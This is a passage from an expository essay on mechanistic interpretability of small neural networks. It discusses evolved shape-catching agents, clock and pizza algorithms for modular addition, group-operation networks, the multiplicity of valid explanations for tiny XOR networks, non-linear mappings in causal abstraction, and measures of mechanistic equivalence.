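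That is a good reason to keep descriptions of the whole agent, but they can be wrong too. Fitzpatrick's agent avoids large circles and catches small diamonds, so "catches circles" is accurate only for the sizes it evolved with. De Pinedo and Noble's proposal also leaves the mechanism open, because even if knowledge belongs to the agent and its environment together, some internal state may still carry the information that determines which way the agent goes.

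### Task, definition and intervention

The cue an agent could use depended on the task. Beer's and Fitzpatrick's agents could use width because every circle was 30 units wide and every diamond 42.4. Fitzpatrick also tried evolving agents with circles and diamonds of equal width, with limited success. The best one reached a set distance from the object at a set time, then drifted closer or further away depending on small differences in the readings. He thought that varying the sizes of both shapes would work better, but he didn't have enough computing power. An agent that succeeded in such a task could not rely on width alone, so it would be more plausible to claim that it represented shape.

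The disagreement comes partly from how "representation" is defined. If a representation is just information that the agent uses, Hope's reversal of a similar agent's choices is good evidence that the agent represents the shape or its response to it. Beer wanted internal states that stood in for things outside the agent and that people could interpret individually. The units that Hope held at their averages might not meet that standard, so his result and Beer's doubts could both be correct, even for the same network.

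Switching the object's shape shows when the agent still responds to new input, and perturbing a unit shows when the outcome is sensitive to that unit. Like Hope's method, neither can distinguish a state that means "this is a circle" from one that means "approach". A different intervention could do so in agents evolved with a signal that sometimes reversed the task, so that they had to catch diamonds. An experimenter could copy a hidden state from an ordinary circle trial into a diamond trial with the task reversed. The agent should move away if the state meant "circle" and catch the diamond if it meant "approach". The agent should also catch the diamond if the copied state has no effect, so the experimenter would need to repeat the swap in an ordinary diamond trial, where either meaning should make the agent catch the diamond instead of avoiding it.

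## When several interpretations fit the same network

Even a complete analysis of a small network may not lead to a single interpretation. Researchers have examined this most closely in networks that do modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P. Hours on a clock face work this way with P = 12, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Several groups have analysed such networks down to the individual weights and described different algorithms.

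### Adding by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly got the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it rather suddenly began to get those right too. This delayed improvement on unseen pairs is known as grokking.

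According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/P. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to P. The network then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles:

$$\cos w_k(a+b) = \cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb - \sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$

A similar identity gives the sine. Together they turn the circle by a and then by b. Each possible answer c receives the score

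$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

where αₖ is the weight given to each frequency. At the right answer, every cosine is 1.

The network needs several frequencies because a single one barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first frequency, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. But if all five frequencies have equal weight, the wrong answer's total is 1.40, compared with 5 for the right answer.

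The score formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's real scores, and replacing the real scores with the formula's reduced the error on the task. The researchers also ablated frequencies instead of units. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it.

This is strong evidence that the network depends on those five frequencies. But the ablation doesn't show how the network combines the two numbers, because a different algorithm using the same frequencies would give the same results.

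### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues described such an algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They call the rotation method the clock. In their alternative, the pizza, the network starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

With P = 12 and a frequency of 1, the numbers 9 and 5 are at 270° and 150°. Their midpoint is at 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 30°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and so does every other pair with its midpoint on that line. The network therefore only has to compute which line the midpoint is on, as if the circle were cut into slices and opposite slices had the same answer.

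This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 0 and 6 have a different sum from 1 and 7, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Using several frequencies can help, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

In an ideal pizza, the score of the right answer depends on how far apart a and b are, because each frequency's contribution is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. An ideal clock has no such dependence. Zhong and colleagues measure this dependence with a metric they call distance irrelevance.

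Their second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of slightly moving the two input points:

$$s_g = \text{average of } \mathrm{sim}\Big(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\Big)$$

Here Q is the score of answer c, E is the list of numbers the network uses to encode an input, and sim is 1 for effects in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. An ideal pizza uses only the sum of the two points, so moving either one has the same effect and the measure is 1. For an ideal clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs of inputs. Two example networks scored 99.37 and 33.36 per cent.

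The clock also fits Nanda and colleagues' network better than the pizza does. For each key frequency, they found that a simple sine or cosine of a + b accounted for between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variation in the combined hidden activity that the output weights use. In an ideal pizza network, it would account for only 8/π², or about 81 per cent.

A network's architecture and training settings affect whether it develops the clock or the pizza algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues also found other solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more general algorithm that covers the different solutions. This account leaves out the step on which the clock and the pizza differ, so it can be correct without the two being the same.

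### From addition to other operations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The ways of reordering five objects form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues extended the rotation account to such groups. They proposed that the network assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each operation, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The score for answer c is then the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

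$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}$$

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the earlier formula is a special case.

Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained to combine reorderings of five or six objects, and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the networks use cosets, which here are sets of reorderings that have an effect in common, such as moving the first object to third place. If one reordering moves the first object to third place and the next moves whatever is in third place to second, together they move the first object to second place. A network could find the answer by combining such facts.

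These accounts are hard to tell apart by measuring correlations or removing the matrix components. A permutation can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones that records where each object goes, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. Activity built from information about cosets can therefore look like activity built from the matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' account, and removing it can harm the network's performance just as much.

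Wu and colleagues applied a stricter test. They tried to use an interpretation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network with less calculation than trying every input. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone, but a fuller account that drew on both gave them one for many networks. So the earlier accounts were incomplete rather than entirely wrong.

For modular multiplication, the disagreement came largely from the choice of mathematical description. In earlier work, these networks seemed to need all the Fourier frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the apparent complexity came from using the Fourier transform suited to addition.

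Multiplication turns into addition if we write the numbers as powers. With P = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, ignoring multiples of 7:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, we write them as powers of 3 and add the exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. This gives the right answer, because 3⁵ and 12 both leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. If a network encodes the numbers as a sine and cosine that go once round the circle in order of their exponents, the pattern has one frequency. If we put the same numbers in their usual order, the pattern contains every frequency in equal strength. Both descriptions are exact, but only the first makes the algorithm easy to see.

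### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

All these researchers proposed a few interpretations and tested them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead tried to list every interpretation that passed the usual tests. To make this feasible, they used small networks trained on simple logical functions. Their first example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

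They searched in two ways. One was to look for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave every correct answer when everything else was removed, and then for ways to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. Applying the gates to the labels in one layer had to give the labels in the next. The other was to start with an algorithm and look for groups of units that matched its intermediate results. These matches had to correctly predict the outcome of every interchange intervention.

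| Search | Criterion | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No errors when run alone | 85 |
| Labellings of those circuits | Consistent from layer to layer | 45,543 |
| Matches for two chosen algorithms | 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy | 159 |

The researchers did not count trivial variants, such as those made by exchanging the labels 0 and 1. Larger networks had more interpretations. As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit labelling. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the counts, at least up to four functions.

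The counts show that these criteria don't pick out a single explanation, but the counts also overstate how much the explanations disagree. The researchers didn't require a circuit to be as small as possible, so a working circuit with a harmless connection added could count as another circuit.

Some labellings also differ in predictions that the first search didn't test. For example, a network might compute p, the number of inputs that are on, and q, the larger of 3p − 2 and zero. Its output is 2p − q, and anything above 0.5 counts as on.

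| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 4 | 0 |

We could label p "at least one input is on" and q "both inputs are on". With different cut-off points, we could also reverse the labels. Both labellings are consistent with XOR, which is true when at least one input is on but not both. To test them, we can copy the value of p from a run with both inputs on into a run with neither on. Then p is 2, q is 0 and the output is 4, which counts as on. This matches the first labelling, under which the altered state means "at least one, but not both". Under the second, the output should be off. Copying p in this way might eliminate many of the 45,543 labellings.

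The 159 matches had already passed such tests, but two matches can both be right. Suppose the first hidden layer has units for "at least one is on", "both are on" and "the first is on". The second layer could use these to work out "only the first is on" and "only the second is on", and the output could check whether either is true. One algorithm would then describe the first layer and another the second, and interchange interventions could confirm both because the network uses both sets of intermediate results.

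Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second criterion makes sense if an explanation is supposed to identify the only place where the network computes something. It is less convincing when the two explanations describe successive stages of one computation, or two copies of a result. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

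### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of whole units. As the number-matching networks showed, a variable can instead correspond to a direction spread over several units, and a more flexible mapping can fit more than one program. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Any algorithm for the task can then pass every interchange intervention on any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

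1. The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, even if there are infinitely many.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under the second assumption, the mapping can identify the input from the activations and assign each variable the value it would have in the algorithm for that input. A swap combines a variable's value from one input with the remaining state from another. When this combination matches no real input, the mapping can translate it into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The mapping therefore performs much of the computation that the researcher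 attributes to the network.

The hand-built robot doesn't meet the second assumption. Readings of 0.9 and 0.4 give its hidden units the same activations as readings of 0.6 and 0.1, so no mapping can recover which pair the robot received. The theorem may therefore not apply to small networks that discard information, but that doesn't justify using unrestricted mappings to study them.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such mappings can be found in practice. They trained small networks to take two pairs of items and decide whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear mappings, algorithms that first compared the items within a pair fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier layers. With a more flexible, non-linear mapping, they fitted every layer almost perfectly. This mapping scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights.

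The researchers tested an algorithm in language models for completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The non-linear mapping matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models, which couldn't do the task. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem occurs in practice even in cases the theorem doesn't cover. However, the match didn't hold for names that the researchers hadn't used to find the mapping.

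That failure is central to Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some mapping can fit, because the mapping shows how to make the network behave as the algorithm predicts. But they say that not every such algorithm explains what the network does.

Their example also compares two pairs. Suppose a system stores whether the first pair matches and also stores the final answer, but has no separate state for the second pair. A researcher can use those two states to work out whether the second pair matches, and can even "change" this missing result by altering how the system calculates the final answer. But we might not want to explain the system's success by saying it represents the second comparison.

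Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, and can tell up from down, should be able to use the same method on arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task.

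This is a good reply, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on how complex a mapping may be. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear mappings when researchers have reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Some networks encode it nonlinearly, so allowing only linear mappings can hide a correct interpretation. In a small network, a researcher can at least test the mapping on new kinds of input and, as with probes, compare the results with those from networks with random weights.

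### Two networks that draw the same picture

Different networks can also produce the same output through different mechanisms. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) studied this with networks that each draw a single image, taking a pixel's position as input and outputting its colour. A hidden unit's activations over all positions also form an image, which shows everything the unit does.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images they liked and the program produced mutated versions for the next choice. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to reproduce the same images, then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network for a skull, some single weights opened and closed the mouth or made an eye wink, while the rest of the face stayed recognisable. In the trained network, changing a single weight mostly distorted the image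 without altering a meaningful feature.

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis" calls the evolved representation unified and factored because the network reuses common structure and controls different features separately. It calls the trained representation fractured and entangled because the network splits common structure into separate pieces and mixes the control of different features.

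The contrast has several possible causes. People had been choosing among mutated images for many generations, which probably favoured networks whose mutations produced appealing changes, while gradient descent optimised only the final picture. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of evolution from the effects of human selection or the path the images took. The trained network might also have a way to open the mouth by changing many weights at once, which changing one weight at a time would miss. "Mouth" and "wink" are also human categories, although the evolved network's response to small changes gives some reason to use them. These small networks can't show whether large models have the same problem.

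### When two interpretations count as the same

Researchers need to know which differences matter before they can decide whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They approximate this equivalence without first writing down either interpretation.

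Their method compares two networks by making variants of each, altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. It then checks whether a network's hidden activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. Closeness means how well a linear function of one network's activity predicts the other's. If the two networks work the same way, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant.

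Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods, so the score also reflected how similar the methods were.

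This is encouraging because the researchers knew the right answers. But to use the method, researchers must already know which parts of a network don't matter, and that is often what they are trying to find out. The method also compares networks by how well one's activity predicts the other's, so a feature that accounts for little of the activity could affect the behaviour without affecting the score much. Equivalence still depends on the chosen level of detail, so four different ways of sorting can be the same interpretation for someone who only wants to know whether a network sorts or counts.

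If two interpretations of one network make the same predictions for every input and intervention that both describe, they are harmless alternatives, and researchers can use whichever is more convenient. The two ways of ordering numbers in the multiplication network are an example. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different quantities but predict the same experimental results.

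The clock and pizza interpretations conflict because they predict different effects when someone slightly moves one input point. The two labellings of p and q also conflict, but they make the same predictions for every ordinary run, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

Whether a difference matters depends on how detailed the claim is, as with the altered states that Grant and colleagues studied. For example, if a unit receives x + y, raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1 leaves its input unchanged. Two researchers who disagree only about the values of x and y could therefore predict the same behaviour, but measuring x would show which of them was right.
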